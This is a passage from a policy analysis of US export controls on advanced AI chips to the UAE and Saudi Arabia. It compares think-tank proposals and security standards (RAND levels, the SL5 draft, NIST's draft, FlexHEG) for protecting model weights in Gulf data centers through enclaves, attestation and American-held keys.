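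G42 said in a press release carried by Medianet (2025) that the RTE would govern the chips and had approval under Commerce and BIS guidelines. The Commerce statement does not name the RTE, so the public has only G42's word that the license terms are the same as the RTE, or nearly so.

In January 2026 Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, urged Commerce to publish the requirements, calling the existing wording a "vague mandate". He argued that chipmakers and data center companies need to know the rules before they invest at scale, and that common public standards would hold every partner to the same protocols. Publication would also let outside experts check whether the requirements account for a host that wants to steal a model.

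The approvals were small compared with the plans. Soliman estimated that each gigawatt requires roughly 500,000 chips. At that rate, 35,000 chips would supply about 7 percent of one gigawatt and 1.4 percent of the full campus. Semafor's *Abu Dhabi's G42 secures Nvidia chips but says needs far more* (2025) described them as enough for the campus's first phase. G42 had earlier sought 100,000 chips a year, and Humain had announced plans for 600,000. Both companies would need more licenses, and each one would give Washington an opportunity to tighten the terms.

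Deliveries were slow. According to Just Security, Humain received at least some Blackwell chips, the family that includes the GB300, in December 2025. The UAE's ambassador in Washington announced in May 2026 that the first Nvidia shipments had reached the UAE. By July, G42 had received only a first batch, and neither side disclosed its size.

### The rule of July 2026

BIS then largely ended case-by-case licensing for G42 through a rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). The rule took effect on July 10 and appeared in the Federal Register four days later. It removed the UAE from two groups of countries of concern, those for chemical and biological weapons and for missile technology, and put it in Country Group A:5 with Washington's closest export control partners.

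On its own, the move would have ended the license requirement for advanced chips throughout the UAE, because BIS did not enforce that requirement for A:5 countries. BIS kept it in place but exempted shipments whose ultimate consignee and end users are all on a list of approved entities. The list covers:

- Emirati government agencies, including the Ministry of Defense, but not state-owned companies or government contractors
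- G42 and Core42, until April 6, 2027
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries

BIS also said it intends to look favorably on license applications involving MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment fund. Other companies can apply to join the list. The Commerce Secretary decides within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser.

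The rule contains no security requirements for data centers and does not mention the RTE, enclaves, attestation or keys. BIS justified the UAE's new status by citing the country's own trade controls, the American export control officer stationed there, and Emirati help in the war with Iran. These are reasons to expect the UAE to prevent chips from being diverted, but they have little bearing on whether a data center operator can read a model's weights. The approval of government agencies also now lets the host state own the most advanced chips directly, with no end date and no published security terms.

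BIS's rules on forbidden end uses and end users, in Part 744 of the export regulations, still apply after approval. The American companies can also use an exception that covers security equipment and other sensitive goods, while G42 and Core42 can receive only advanced computing items, according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq.

### Do the earlier security terms still apply?

Just Security argued that the conditions on earlier shipments lapsed because Commerce had imposed them through licenses that G42 no longer needs. As a result, it said, China might find it easier to use chips in the UAE remotely, and model weights might become harder to protect from cyber theft, because the American government now has less visibility and legal authority in the Gulf. It found no new security commitment by the UAE in return.

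Senator Elizabeth Warren also attacked the rule and called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about its national security risks, according to the CNBC report *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). CNBC also reported that MGX had made a $2 billion investment using a cryptocurrency from a company affiliated with the Trump family.

Al Kaissi said the claim that G42 would relax its security "makes no sense and is inaccurate", and that G42 would still implement the environment it had designed with American and Microsoft input.

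Both sides can be right, because Al Kaissi described what G42 intends to do and the critics described what Washington can require. G42 has a business reason to follow through, since it needs BIS's approval again in April 2027 and BIS will look at its compliance record. Before July, G42 had to satisfy the terms of each license if it wanted the next one. Now it keeps to the RTE under its agreement with Microsoft and by its own choice. If G42 changed the RTE next month, the July rule would not obviously give BIS grounds to object before April.

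The critics' point matters more for the three-part condition. An operator can volunteer guards and logs, which may deter outside thieves, but a protection against the operator is of little use if the operator can drop it at will. Washington no longer requires American laboratories to insist on enclaves, though nothing in the July rule prevents a laboratory from doing so in its own contract with G42.

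BIS restored part of its control in November 2026 with its interim rule on remote access. Suppliers need a license once a data center offers companies from China and other restricted countries more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). The requirement is in Part 744 of the regulations, which the July approvals do not override, so it should bind G42 too. The rule addresses much of the concern about Chinese customers but not the security of American model weights.

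The November rule also formally rescinded the Diffusion Framework, which had remained in the regulations unenforced since May 2025. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explained that BIS also removed the control on model weights and the special status for data centers. BIS kept the license requirement for the UAE and its exception for preapproved entities. The rescission therefore eliminated the American government's most detailed published security requirements for a foreign data center and the only rule that covered closed weights as a class.

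### The April 2027 deadline

G42 and Core42 have license-free access for 270 days from July 10, ending on April 6, 2027. In its explanation of the rule, BIS wrote that if the two companies fail to "become U.S. companies" by that date, they will have to apply to keep their status. But under the regulation itself, which does not mention becoming American, their authorization expires automatically on April 6 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. So even if G42 moved its headquarters to Delaware, it would still seem to need some action from BIS to keep its access.

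Nobody outside the government appears to know what becoming an American company would involve for G42. Export control specialists told reporters they had never seen such language and did not know whether to take it seriously, according to EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026). G42 might only have to incorporate in an American state, or it might have to sell a majority of its shares to Americans or put its most sensitive operations under a separate board that Americans control.

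Emirati officials had reportedly promised that American investors would own most of G42, and Bloomberg reported in September that the company had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake. When EnterpriseAM asked in early November, G42 pointed to its existing American shareholders and subsidiaries but declined to discuss specifics, and Commerce did not respond.

June Park, a political economist at Singapore Management University, told EnterpriseAM that she expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep its status without restructuring the company. She thinks the ambiguity will last as long as Washington sees commercial benefit and no evidence of risk.

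American ownership of G42 would reduce some of the risks. American courts and regulators would have more power over its owners and directors, and an American parent could refuse an Emirati ministry's order more confidently than the present chairman, who is the UAE's national security adviser. But the machines would still be in Abu Dhabi, with local staff subject to Emirati law. The change in ownership wouldn't affect a technician's access to a server's memory modules, so a laboratory that needs enclaves under Emirati ownership would still need them under American ownership.

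The deadline is also the next point at which Washington could impose the condition on G42 without writing a new rule for everyone. BIS weighs national security, foreign policy and the applicant's compliance capabilities when it considers an application. The July rule describes the scope of an approval only by which goods a company may receive, so BIS would have to write a security condition into G42's entry or accept it as a separate commitment. It would also need to specify which attackers the enclaves must withstand. BIS would be bargaining mostly over future shipments, since the expiry ends permission to buy more chips but would probably not require G42 to remove those already installed.

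Politics could change the terms before then. Democratic lawmakers questioned whether an Emirati purchase of 49 percent of the Trump family's cryptocurrency venture had influenced the chip approvals. Before the November midterm elections, they said they would investigate if they won control of Congress. Soliman, of the Middle East Institute, thought a Democratic House might change the debate but found a complete reversal hard to imagine.

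### Saudi Arabia still needs a license

Humain had the same access as G42 in November 2025 but now has narrower access, because the July rule left out Saudi Arabia. Park said the UAE has a standing status, while Saudi Arabia has a license, which Washington can revoke for a particular product or user.

She offered some reasons for the gap. The UAE has been a Major Defense Partner of the United States since 2024, a status that only India shares, and BIS has an officer there who works with the authorities against smuggling. It is unclear whether Humain has a comparable arrangement. Ties to China are a less convincing explanation, since Congress has worried about both countries. Huawei's cloud business has operated in Saudi Arabia since September 2023. G42 cut its ties to Huawei, but Emirati state funds still invest in China.

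Humain has not published anything about its approval as detailed as G42's description of the RTE, and Commerce has disclosed only the same phrase about "rigorous security and reporting requirements." Washington trusts Saudi Arabia less than the UAE and has kept more control there, so Saudi Arabia is currently the easier case for anyone who wants to require enclaves. Humain wants far more chips than it has permission to buy, with a goal of 6 gigawatts by 2034, and BIS can add terms to each further license.

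Just Security expects Saudi Arabia, other Gulf states and Israel to seek the treatment the UAE received. If they get it on the same terms, BIS will lose the opportunity there too.

### Missiles and drones

The Iran war has shown another physical risk. In March 2026 Iran struck several Amazon facilities, including two in the UAE. In September Amazon said it could not restore data that customers had kept only in one of its data center zones there. Iranian missiles hit Amazon's data centers in Bahrain again in July, after a ceasefire collapsed. Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed it had struck a Bahrain site because the site helped provide intelligence to the American military, and released a video threatening the Stargate UAE campus.

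Enclaves cannot protect a data center from a missile, but a strike would mostly destroy chips, buildings and customers' data. The model owner would still have its weights at home and could send another encrypted copy elsewhere. Encryption also helps a little after a strike, since someone who salvages a disk from the rubble gets only ciphertext if the master key is in the United States.

Dependence on an American keyserver also creates a risk in wartime. A restarted server needs a new key release, so a site that had regained power but not its international cable connections could not resume service. A hospital in Abu Dhabi that relies on the model might reasonably want a local copy of the key for such an emergency, but the three-part condition exists to prevent the host from having one.

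## Think-tank proposals for security conditions on data centers abroad

Officials who want to add security terms when G42's status comes up for renewal in April 2027 can draw on nearly two years of published proposals. Those about the Gulf would mostly require measures already in Supplement No. 10 and G42's own program, such as guards, customer checks and reports on chip locations. Think tanks that recommend confidential computing usually do so to protect foreign customers from American cloud companies. None of the proposals compared here would require a Gulf host operator to use enclaves, remote attestation and American-held keys together. The technical papers that come closest are about chip smuggling or international agreements.

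### What the Gulf proposals ask for

The day after Washington and Abu Dhabi announced their 5-gigawatt campus, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), in *How to Gauge Whether Trump’s AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries*, written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, listed the security measures they thought a good deal should include. The list resembles the Diffusion Framework, which BIS was preparing while Phillips-Robins was an adviser to the Commerce Secretary.

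They wanted companies that receive large numbers of chips to cut financial ties to China and Russia and remove Chinese and Russian technology. Data centers that develop or deploy advanced models would follow the National Security Agency's guidance on AI security and meet the standard the U.S. government uses for contractors handling unclassified data. Companies would limit what Chinese customers could train remotely, get U.S. permission before passing chips on, and report regularly on their chips' location and their own security. The host government would back these terms with legal guarantees.

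The article calls for "robust verification measures" but does not describe any technical ones, and it does not mention enclaves, attestation or keys. Washington would therefore get much of its information from the host operator.

Ownership terms are also easy to satisfy on paper. G42 gave up its Chinese investments as part of the Microsoft deal, but they reportedly moved to another fund controlled by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the national security adviser who chairs G42 (Egan 2025, *Global Compute and National Security*). A requirement for attestation reports, which the chip signs, would be harder to satisfy only on paper.

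Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy relied on the threat of ending future export licenses to deter breaches. AI chips need replacing every three to five years, so Washington keeps some leverage even over a company that has all the chips it wants today. The threat is therefore reasonably effective against smuggling, which inspectors can detect by counting chips. It is weaker against the copying of model weights, which leaves nothing missing, so Washington might never find out. Even if it did, the host would have the model immediately and would feel the penalty only when its chips wore out. The proposal also dates from when G42 needed a license for each large purchase, which it currently does not.

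They also suggested steering big shipments to subsidiaries of American companies or joint ventures with them, since Washington has more tools for dealing with companies under its own law. This is the main alternative to confidential computing, and it replaces the untrusted host operator instead of trying to make it safe to use one. The two could be combined, since a joint venture would still employ local technicians.

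Egan, a senior fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), supported the Gulf partnerships if they came with safeguards. She asked for strong cybersecurity and physical security to protect the AI intellectual property stored in the data centers, checks on cloud customers, and measures to stop chips reaching China. She proposed the security requirements of the Diffusion Framework as a baseline. That regulation has been deleted, and it did not require encryption of data in memory or specify who holds the keys.

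Her main hardware proposal was for chips that let an exporter check in real time where its products are. She thought the Defense Department should fund research on this, because the technology needs more testing before commercial chips can include it. She also suggested that the State Department explore such safeguards with Gulf governments in return for larger shipments. Location checks would help against smuggling but would not protect model weights from the host operator.

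According to Egan, the May 2025 deal would reportedly let the UAE import 500,000 advanced chips a year, with 20 percent going to G42 and the rest to American companies. A condition on G42's own chips would therefore cover about 100,000 a year, which makes it easier for Washington to demand. American tenants in a building run by G42 would still have much the same problem with physical access.

In early 2026, *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (Soliman 2026) called on Commerce to publish its license requirements but proposed no terms of its own. Soliman expected the requirements to cover site security, cybersecurity and leaks of technology to restricted countries. He also wanted Commerce to set a fixed delivery timetable and create a framework that the other Gulf states, East Africa and South Asia could adopt. If the existing licenses do not mention enclaves, using them as a template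 would repeat the omission in more countries.

Hussain (2026), in *U.S.-UAE AI Cooperation*, a report for the New Lines Institute think tank, proposed a two-tier scheme based on the frequency and timing of diversions. Under the first tier, Washington would set the size of later shipments according to how many chips approved Emirati companies buy and how often chips seem to have gone to China. Under the second, officials would use intelligence assessments of when and how transfers happen to distinguish illegal diversion of American chips from ordinary Emirati trade with China in older chips. Location trackers, which Washington has reportedly hidden in some shipments, would become an official part of the arrangement.

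Hussain's scheme does not cover model weights, but its graduated penalty is more practical than Carnegie's. Officials may hesitate to end a multibillion-dollar partnership over one suspicious event, but cutting the next shipment by a tenth is easier. The graduated penalty could also be adapted to enclaves. An American keyserver would record every server that requested a key and failed the attestation check, and Washington could base penalties on the number of failures. Officials would have to investigate before punishing anyone, because some failures would come from faulty software updates.

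### Enclaves as a selling point

Egan names confidential computing, but in a recommendation about winning over customers. Foreign governments worry that American cloud companies could expose their data to American surveillance or courts, so she wants Washington to promote enclaves that keep even the American provider from reading a customer's data. She cites the cloud that Microsoft and Core42 built for the Abu Dhabi government.

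The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, recommended that the American AI Exports Program prioritize packages that include confidential computing and data centers in the buyer's country where sovereignty is a concern. CNAS (2026) also urged the program to support confidential computing, noting in April that at least two American cloud providers already offered it in data centers in countries including Brazil, India and South Africa.

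These proposals use the hardware to keep a customer's data hidden from the cloud provider. The three-part condition would use the same hardware to protect an American laboratory from the Gulf operator. The two uses are compatible. A Riyadh hospital could release the key to its patient records, and an American laboratory the key to its model weights, to the same enclave after each had checked the attestation report. The host operator would receive neither key.

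The hospital and the laboratory would have difficulty agreeing on the program inside the enclave. A malicious program could send the records elsewhere, so the hospital would have to inspect the code that the laboratory uses to run its model, or trust an auditor who had inspected it. The laboratory would have the same worry about any code the hospital added.

### The most explicit proposal

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) comes closest to writing confidential computing into export policy. It notes that chips, unlike the inert chemical and biological materials that governments also control, can be designed to check their surroundings and lock themselves if someone tampers with them. Much of the technology already exists. Companies use the confidential computing and trusted execution environment in Nvidia's H100 for privacy, and the proposal would adapt such features to national security.

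The adapted chip would disable its key functions if it detected that it had crossed an unauthorized border or been tampered with. It would also need periodic authorization from the compute provider. Connecting it to a larger network of chips or changing how it operates would require explicit permission, to prevent anyone from secretly assembling more computing power than an agreement allowed. Export enforcement officers would still conduct inspections.

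These features would help with a weakness of ordinary export controls. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the controls give officials no way to check how a buyer uses chips after the sale, detect diversion through third countries, or stop restricted parties from getting the same computing power through the cloud, even though the controls depend on all three.

In Abu Dhabi, the scheme would address a risk that the three-part condition does not. If the host state seized the data center, it could not keep running its own models there after the chips' current permission expired.

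The scheme protects model weights less well because a chip in the right country with valid permission could still run with confidential computing switched off. To prevent this, the US government would have to add the keyserver's attestation check.

Making the compute provider the authorizer is also a problem in the Gulf, where the provider could be G42. A host that authorizes its own chips is under no outside control. The power would have to go to the chip maker, an American cloud company or the U.S. government, each of which would alarm a Gulf buyer to a different degree.

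*Superintelligence Strategy* acknowledges that changes to firmware, the low-level software that controls a chip, are "not intended to achieve perfect security." This limitation matters more for chips in the Gulf than for chips in an American company's building, because a host operator there has years of undisturbed access to the hardware and can practice attacks on spare units.

Critics also object more broadly to government controls on chips. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that these controls would be at least a government-mandated vulnerability in all advanced AI hardware, and at worst a backdoor for surveillance. It also predicts that they would push some users into an underground market. The paper was discussing chips that examine what users are computing, mainly as a tool of domestic policy.

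The objection applies in part to self-disabling chips. They need not report what anyone is computing, but an attacker who obtained the authorizing key might be able to switch off chips in many countries at once. The danger is smaller with an enclave that receives the key to a model's weights only after attestation. Someone who took over the laboratory's keyserver could steal or withhold its models, which would be serious, but other customers' work on the same chips would continue.

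CNAS wrote in April 2026 that many countries fear "kill switches" in American technology, though it allowed that these fears may be overblown. A chip that stops working without American permission would justify them. Withholding a model key is a milder form of the same power, and a Gulf government would probably see the similarity.

### Tying weights to particular chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes model weights that only certain chips can decrypt. Each chip would have an enclave and a private key that never leaves the chip. The model owner would encrypt the weights with the matching public key, making the file useless on any other chip. This is meant to help inspectors monitor an international agreement, since they could find every place a model runs if they knew which chips can run it.

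For a data center in Abu Dhabi, this would move the key that controls access to the weights from Virginia to a chip in the host operator's building. The site could restart in wartime without a connection to the United States, but the laboratory could no longer shut the site out. Encrypting the weights to a chip's key determines only which chip can decrypt them, so the enclave would still need a way to block a program written to copy them out.

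According to the paper, this mechanism would probably not withstand physical attacks that extract a chip's private key unless designers harden the chips substantially. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes one way to do this, a design the verification paper calls FlexHEG. A secure processor would encrypt and decrypt the data, and a secure enclosure around the hardware would make it difficult to extract weights or keys. According to the FlexHEG paper, engineers could develop this design in the coming years, but confidential computing on GPUs still lacked some functions.

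The paper also interpreted the Diffusion Framework more broadly than the rule's text supports. It described the narrow API requirement as a way to stop theft "even by rogue employees with physical access", but an API limit cannot do that without memory encryption. It predicted that such rules would create demand for confidential computing. The paper shows how the Framework might have led to enclaves if BIS had kept it and enforced its purpose as well as its wording.

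The verification paper also suggests splitting the model. Two sites would each hold part of the weights, or a monitored data center would perform a small but essential part of the calculation, such as a single layer. If an American site held that layer, the host operator would never have all the weights, even if an attack defeated the enclaves.

Distance would limit the speed. Abu Dhabi and Virginia are about 11,000 kilometers apart, and light travels through fiber at about 200,000 kilometers per second:

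2 × 11,000 km ÷ 200,000 km per second = 0.11 seconds

If every token needs one round trip, each conversation could produce at most about nine tokens a second. That is tolerable for a chat but slow for a model that generates thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers. The host operator would also see the missing layer's inputs and outputs and could use them to train a substitute. Encrypting the rest of the calculation would prevent that, but would again require an enclave.

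### The proposals compared

The table compares six of these proposals with the three-part condition. "Absent" means that the proposal's security terms do not cover the point.

| Proposal | Enclaves | Attestation, and who checks it | Who holds the keys to the weights | What the condition attaches to | On a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-part condition | Required | Required; a verifier in the United States | An American keyserver | Weights, through the chip license | No key at the next restart |
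| Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy | Absent | Absent; the operator reports to Washington | Absent | Operator and chips | End of future export licenses |
| Egan | Named, to protect customers' data | Exporters check chip location only | Absent | Operator and chips | Absent from the Gulf terms |
| Soliman | Absent | Absent | Absent | Chip license | Absent |
| Hussain | Absent | Location trackers only | Absent | Chips | Tighter limits on later shipments |
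| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Named, as technology to adapt | Required; the compute provider authorizes chips | The scheme controls chips, not weights | Chips | Chip disables or limits itself |
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | Required | Absent from this mechanism | The chips themselves | Weights | Other chips cannot decrypt the weights |

The four Gulf proposals leave open who would hold the keys, probably because they were written to guard against theft by China. CSIS (2025) described the Diffusion Framework's control on model weights as closing a gap in protection against cyber theft. Experts who spoke to Transformer, a publication that covers AI, feared that adversaries such as China could more easily steal models trained abroad. One of them, Yusuf Mahmood of RAND, expected weights to be "significantly harder" to secure there. Guards and audits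 are sensible remedies when a partner has weak defenses, but not when the partner wants the model for itself.

The proposals also differ in what they attach the condition to. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes in *U.S. AI Statecraft* the Validated End User program, which approved operators in advance. This approach lets BIS judge a whole company once, but the approval's value depends on the company's later conduct. A condition on model weights would apply regardless of who runs the data center. The legal basis for such a condition survives because, as *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) notes, dropping the Framework left the Export Control Reform Act and the export regulations intact.

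### Objections to imposing any conditions

Egan argued in July 2025 that Chinese suppliers could not meet demand at home, let alone supply the Gulf's plans in the near term, if strict American terms led Gulf states to look to China. She cited an estimate that Chinese hardware was at least four years behind, but recommended that Washington keep watching for change. Six months later, Hussain noted that Huawei was exploring exports of its older Ascend 910B chips to markets including the Middle East, which suggests that China could supply some chips, but not at the quality or scale of the American deals.

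The objection that security conditions would push buyers to other suppliers is weaker if the condition applies to model weights rather than chips. A Gulf company that refused enclaves could not run closed American models on its own servers, but it could keep its Nvidia chips and run any model with published weights. It would have less reason to switch suppliers, although Washington would have given up its strongest threat, which is to withhold the chips.

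A condition that kept chips in a warehouse while engineers set up enclaves could cost a data center's owner more in delay than in security equipment. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) modeled a 100-megawatt data center in the United States worth roughly $10 billion over its life. In the model, a three-month delay cost about $178 million and a one-year delay about $550 million, more than a doubling of electricity prices would cost.

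Washington could avoid much of that by letting the chips ship and run other paid work, and requiring the site's machines to pass the check before the laboratory sends its model weights there. The license would still have to contain the requirement from the start, because the host operator has less reason to accept it once the chips are delivered.

Someone must also check the attestation reports. Egan describes BIS as overwhelmed, with a licensing workload that has doubled in a decade and computer systems from the early 2000s. The laboratory is better placed to run the verifier because it already has a strong interest in protecting its weights. But a laboratory that earns large revenues from a Gulf site may be tempted to approve a machine that narrowly fails, so BIS would want the right to audit the verifier's logs.

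The Carnegie researchers' 2026 paper shifts their emphasis, urging democracies to build AI infrastructure together so that authoritarian states do not pull ahead. It ranks the UAE with the United States as the most attractive places to build, mostly because projects there move quickly, but estimates that an 18-month war delay would drop the UAE to fourth among ten countries. Moving capacity to allied countries would leave fewer American models in the hands of hosts Washington distrusts, but a lab that wanted to serve Saudi hospitals locally would still have to put its model weights in Saudi Arabia.

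Brookings may produce a more detailed set of conditions. In its August 2026 paper, it asked which workloads the United States should allow in which countries and on what terms, and distinguished sites run by American cloud companies from those run by foreign companies. The paper does not set any terms, but Brookings plans to publish its framework and policy options over nine months, which would end in early May 2027, about a month after G42's current authorization expires.

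## Security standards that say what enclaves must withstand

If a license only required enclaves, G42 could comply by switching on whatever confidential computing its chips support. BIS would also have to specify which attackers the enclaves must withstand and how an inspector would check. Several published documents cover parts of this, but most assume that whoever is defending the weights also runs the building, which is not the case in Abu Dhabi.

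### RAND's five levels

The usual vocabulary for these standards comes from RAND (2024), whose researchers interviewed 32 security and AI experts and listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights. They sorted attackers into five grades by resources and skill, then described the minimum defenses against each grade.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Some of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Ordinary commercial security tools |
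| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Guarded data centers; encryption keys in a key management system |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Interfaces that make copying weights hard; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | Confidential computing "when available"; output limits enforced in hardware; four layers |
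| SL5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network; mathematical verification of key hardware; eight layers |

At SL4, RAND stops trusting software and general-purpose hardware at the most critical points, so it introduces confidential computing. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was a strategic next step for protecting weights, but in mid-2024 RAND judged it not yet ready for production.

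Emirati intelligence would probably count as an SL4 attacker, since RAND puts many of the world's intelligence agencies in that grade. But the grades don't account for the advantage of owning the server room. Most of RAND's analysis of state attackers assumes a foreign government working in secret. RAND warns that companies will have a much harder time if their own country's intelligence services have a history of such operations at home. The same equipment would therefore give less protection in Abu Dhabi than in Virginia, even if both sites met every item on the SL4 list.

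RAND also cautions against measuring security by the price of an attack. A host state could develop a technique on one server and reuse it on thousands of identical ones, so the cost per stolen model might be small even if the first attempt was expensive.

A license could require "SL4", but RAND says its lists of security measures are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. The experts disagreed about the top two levels. Some thought SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND concluded that SL5 was not yet achievable and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community.

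### The SL5 Standard

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) began turning the top level, SL5, into requirements in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that brings together engineers from AI laboratories, data center operators and government specialists. This first draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, so that laboratories could reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Its format would suit BIS because it adds to NIST 800-53, which the Diffusion Framework also used.

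The attacker in the draft is equivalent to 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure.

The draft's central idea is the "Weight Enclave", an isolated part of a network, in a single building, that contains every machine with direct access to the weights. It is different from an enclave inside a processor. Only tested and signed code may run there, and programmers may not work in it interactively. Hardware limits how fast data can leave, and anything too large for that limit must be carried on encrypted physical media, such as a disk.

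The surrounding network has no outside connections. Thiergart and colleagues designed it mainly for a laboratory that uses its best models internally to automate AI research. A site in Riyadh that answers requests from Saudi hospitals could not comply because it must connect to its customers. A license that required the whole standard would in practice forbid the service it was meant to secure. RAND had the same problem and called for more research on how to serve customers at SL5.

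### What a foreign-owned site could meet

The building rules follow American requirements for rooms that hold sensitive intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken barrier, normally without windows. Shielding blocks radio signals, and separate power conditioning stops eavesdroppers from using the power line to learn about the computation. People enter through pairs of interlocking doors. Intrusion alarms must bring a response within 5 or 15 minutes, depending on how material in the room is stored. Racks that process the most sensitive models need their own shielding.

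An Emirati company could buy and install all of this, and an American inspector could test it. Most of it is construction work, which Gulf developers do quickly.

The staffing rules are harder to transfer. Two authorized people must be present at all times, and everyone else needs an escort with the highest of five levels of personnel clearance. The organization vets its own staff, and its own chief security officer or site manager accredits the building. This makes sense if the organization is the laboratory that owns the model, but if it is G42, the company the laboratory is worried about certifies itself. Even for American companies, the draft leaves open whether private accreditation gives meaningful assurance and how to screen non-US citizens to an equivalent standard.

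The limit on outgoing data has the same weakness as the Diffusion Framework's cap, because the host operator could remove the device that enforces it.

A laboratory could meet these requirements in a foreign-owned building only by controlling a room inside it, with its own staff, locks and alarms. In Abu Dhabi, this arrangement would resemble Microsoft's existing one, in which an American company runs the site. It would protect weights better than leaving G42 in charge, but Emirati police could still enter the room, and RAND's list of attacks includes armed break-ins and military takeovers.

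### What the accelerators must do

The requirements for accelerators, the GPUs and similar chips that run the models, are easier to apply abroad because they depend on the chip's design. Thiergart and colleagues want the chip to protect the weights even if an attacker controls the host computer or physically attacks the chip.

Each accelerator would have an identity key installed at the factory, in storage that the host computer cannot read, and would use it to sign attestation reports. The accelerator, not the host, would control access to its memory. It would block the host's access before decrypting anything and encrypt the results before restoring access. It would also encrypt traffic to other accelerators and reject firmware without the manufacturer's signature.

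Signed code alone is not enough, because an attacker could run approved operations in a sequence that copies the weights out, which the draft calls a composition attack. The chip's firmware could check that operations run in an approved order, as in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design. The laboratory could instead combine a whole job into one verified program, which takes more work to build but needs no help from the chip maker.

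Because the weights are unencrypted inside the chip while it computes, tamper protection has to cover the computing cores and the accelerator's memory as well as key storage. The chip should detect an attempt to open it, and it might respond by erasing its secrets. The draft leaves the choice of mechanism to each organization's risk assessment, so organizations could claim compliance for chips with very different resistance to drilling or probing.

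Current chips lack some of the needed protections. On Nvidia's Blackwell, the chip family that Commerce approved for G42 and Humain, memory isolation and code checks depend on an enclave in the separate central processor. Vendors' threat models also exclude physical attacks. Chip makers have to add the missing features before they finalize a design, which takes years, and the draft lists as an open question whether suitable chips will be available in time. BIS could hardly require these features when G42's authorization comes up in April 2027, though it could make them a condition of later shipments.

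### The NIST draft

The government's own guidance is less developed. NIST published its draft on AI data center security, SP 800-239, on July 27, 2026, and took comments until September 25. The draft covers the computing environment, or how people access, manage and use the machines and stored data. NIST left the areas where a foreign host has the most power (the site perimeter, the building, the supply chain and the staff) to a related project.

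According to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, the draft describes confidential computing and hardware roots of trust as advances that can improve security and privacy while keeping performance high. A hardware root of trust is the part of a chip that stores the chip's identity and checks the first software it runs, so attestation relies on it. A license writer could not tell from the draft's description how strong either technology must be.

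NIST's list of threats includes insiders, weaknesses in accelerators and altered firmware. One firmware risk involves the baseboard management controller, a small computer on a server's circuit board that lets staff control the machine remotely. Attestation can help if it measures the controller's firmware. In a Gulf data center, though, the host's staff would use the controller legitimately every day.

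The draft treats security as a shared responsibility of operators, customers and model owners, but puts more of the obligations on operators. A license built on the three-part condition would have to assign many of those obligations to someone else.

The guidance is voluntary. The law firm points out that earlier NIST publications became binding through federal contracts, and BIS made 800-53 part of an export rule in the Diffusion Framework. A final version could become binding on Gulf data centers the same way.

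### How specialists rank the work

Specialists rank confidential computing high among the unfinished tasks in AI security. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on structured interviews with leaders from industry, government and civil society, followed by an expert workshop. More than 20 people contributed, and participants scored possible areas of work separately for importance and cost-effectiveness.

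Participants ranked confidential computing fourth in importance, after a national strategy to deter attacks on AI, better sharing of incident information, and permission systems for AI agents. They ranked a tamper-proof hardware module for storing weights eighth. They treated tamper resistance as a separate project, which suggests that they did not expect ordinary confidential computing to provide it. Neither project made the top six for cost-effectiveness, where cheaper work such as a shared library of security resources ranked higher.

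The ranking records the opinions of a small group that overlaps with the people behind the other documents. Three of the authors work for Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, which helped design the interviews and workshop and co-wrote the white paper on confidential inference with Anthropic. The authors disclosed that some recommendations, including more red-teaming and auditing, could expand Irregular's market, and independent reviewers checked the paper for bias. Two of the authors also worked on RAND's 2024 report, and three are among the contributors thanked in the SL5 draft. Agreement among these documents is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three independent groups would be.

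### A chip that erases its secrets

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, a paper commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, proposes sealing the AI chip and all its memory in an enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor, to resist tampering by the chip's owner. All data going in or out would pass through the guarantee processor, which could encrypt and sign it. A technician would have to break through the enclosure to attach a probe to the memory.

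Opening it would set off a response that wipes the secrets on both chips, including the key for signing attestation reports. Someone who broke in clumsily would end up with a chip that no keyserver trusts. The manufacturer could also design the response to blow microscopic fuses, destroying the chip.

The paper names deployment in less trusted countries as one use, in which the devices would also enforce the laboratory's safeguards against misuse.

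The designers tried to make the system acceptable to the chip's owner as well. Anyone could inspect the open-source design for hidden functions, and the erasing mechanism would be separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely. But the designers suggest that chips might have to install a firmware update about every three months or stop working, which would revive the fear of kill switches.

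The enclosure would complicate repairs. NIST notes that hardware in the largest AI data centers fails daily and sometimes hourly. If opening a unit erases it, staff would have to replace the whole unit. Because failures are frequent, a dishonest host would also have a plausible excuse for broken units. The laboratory would need to track every failed device and get some back for examination.

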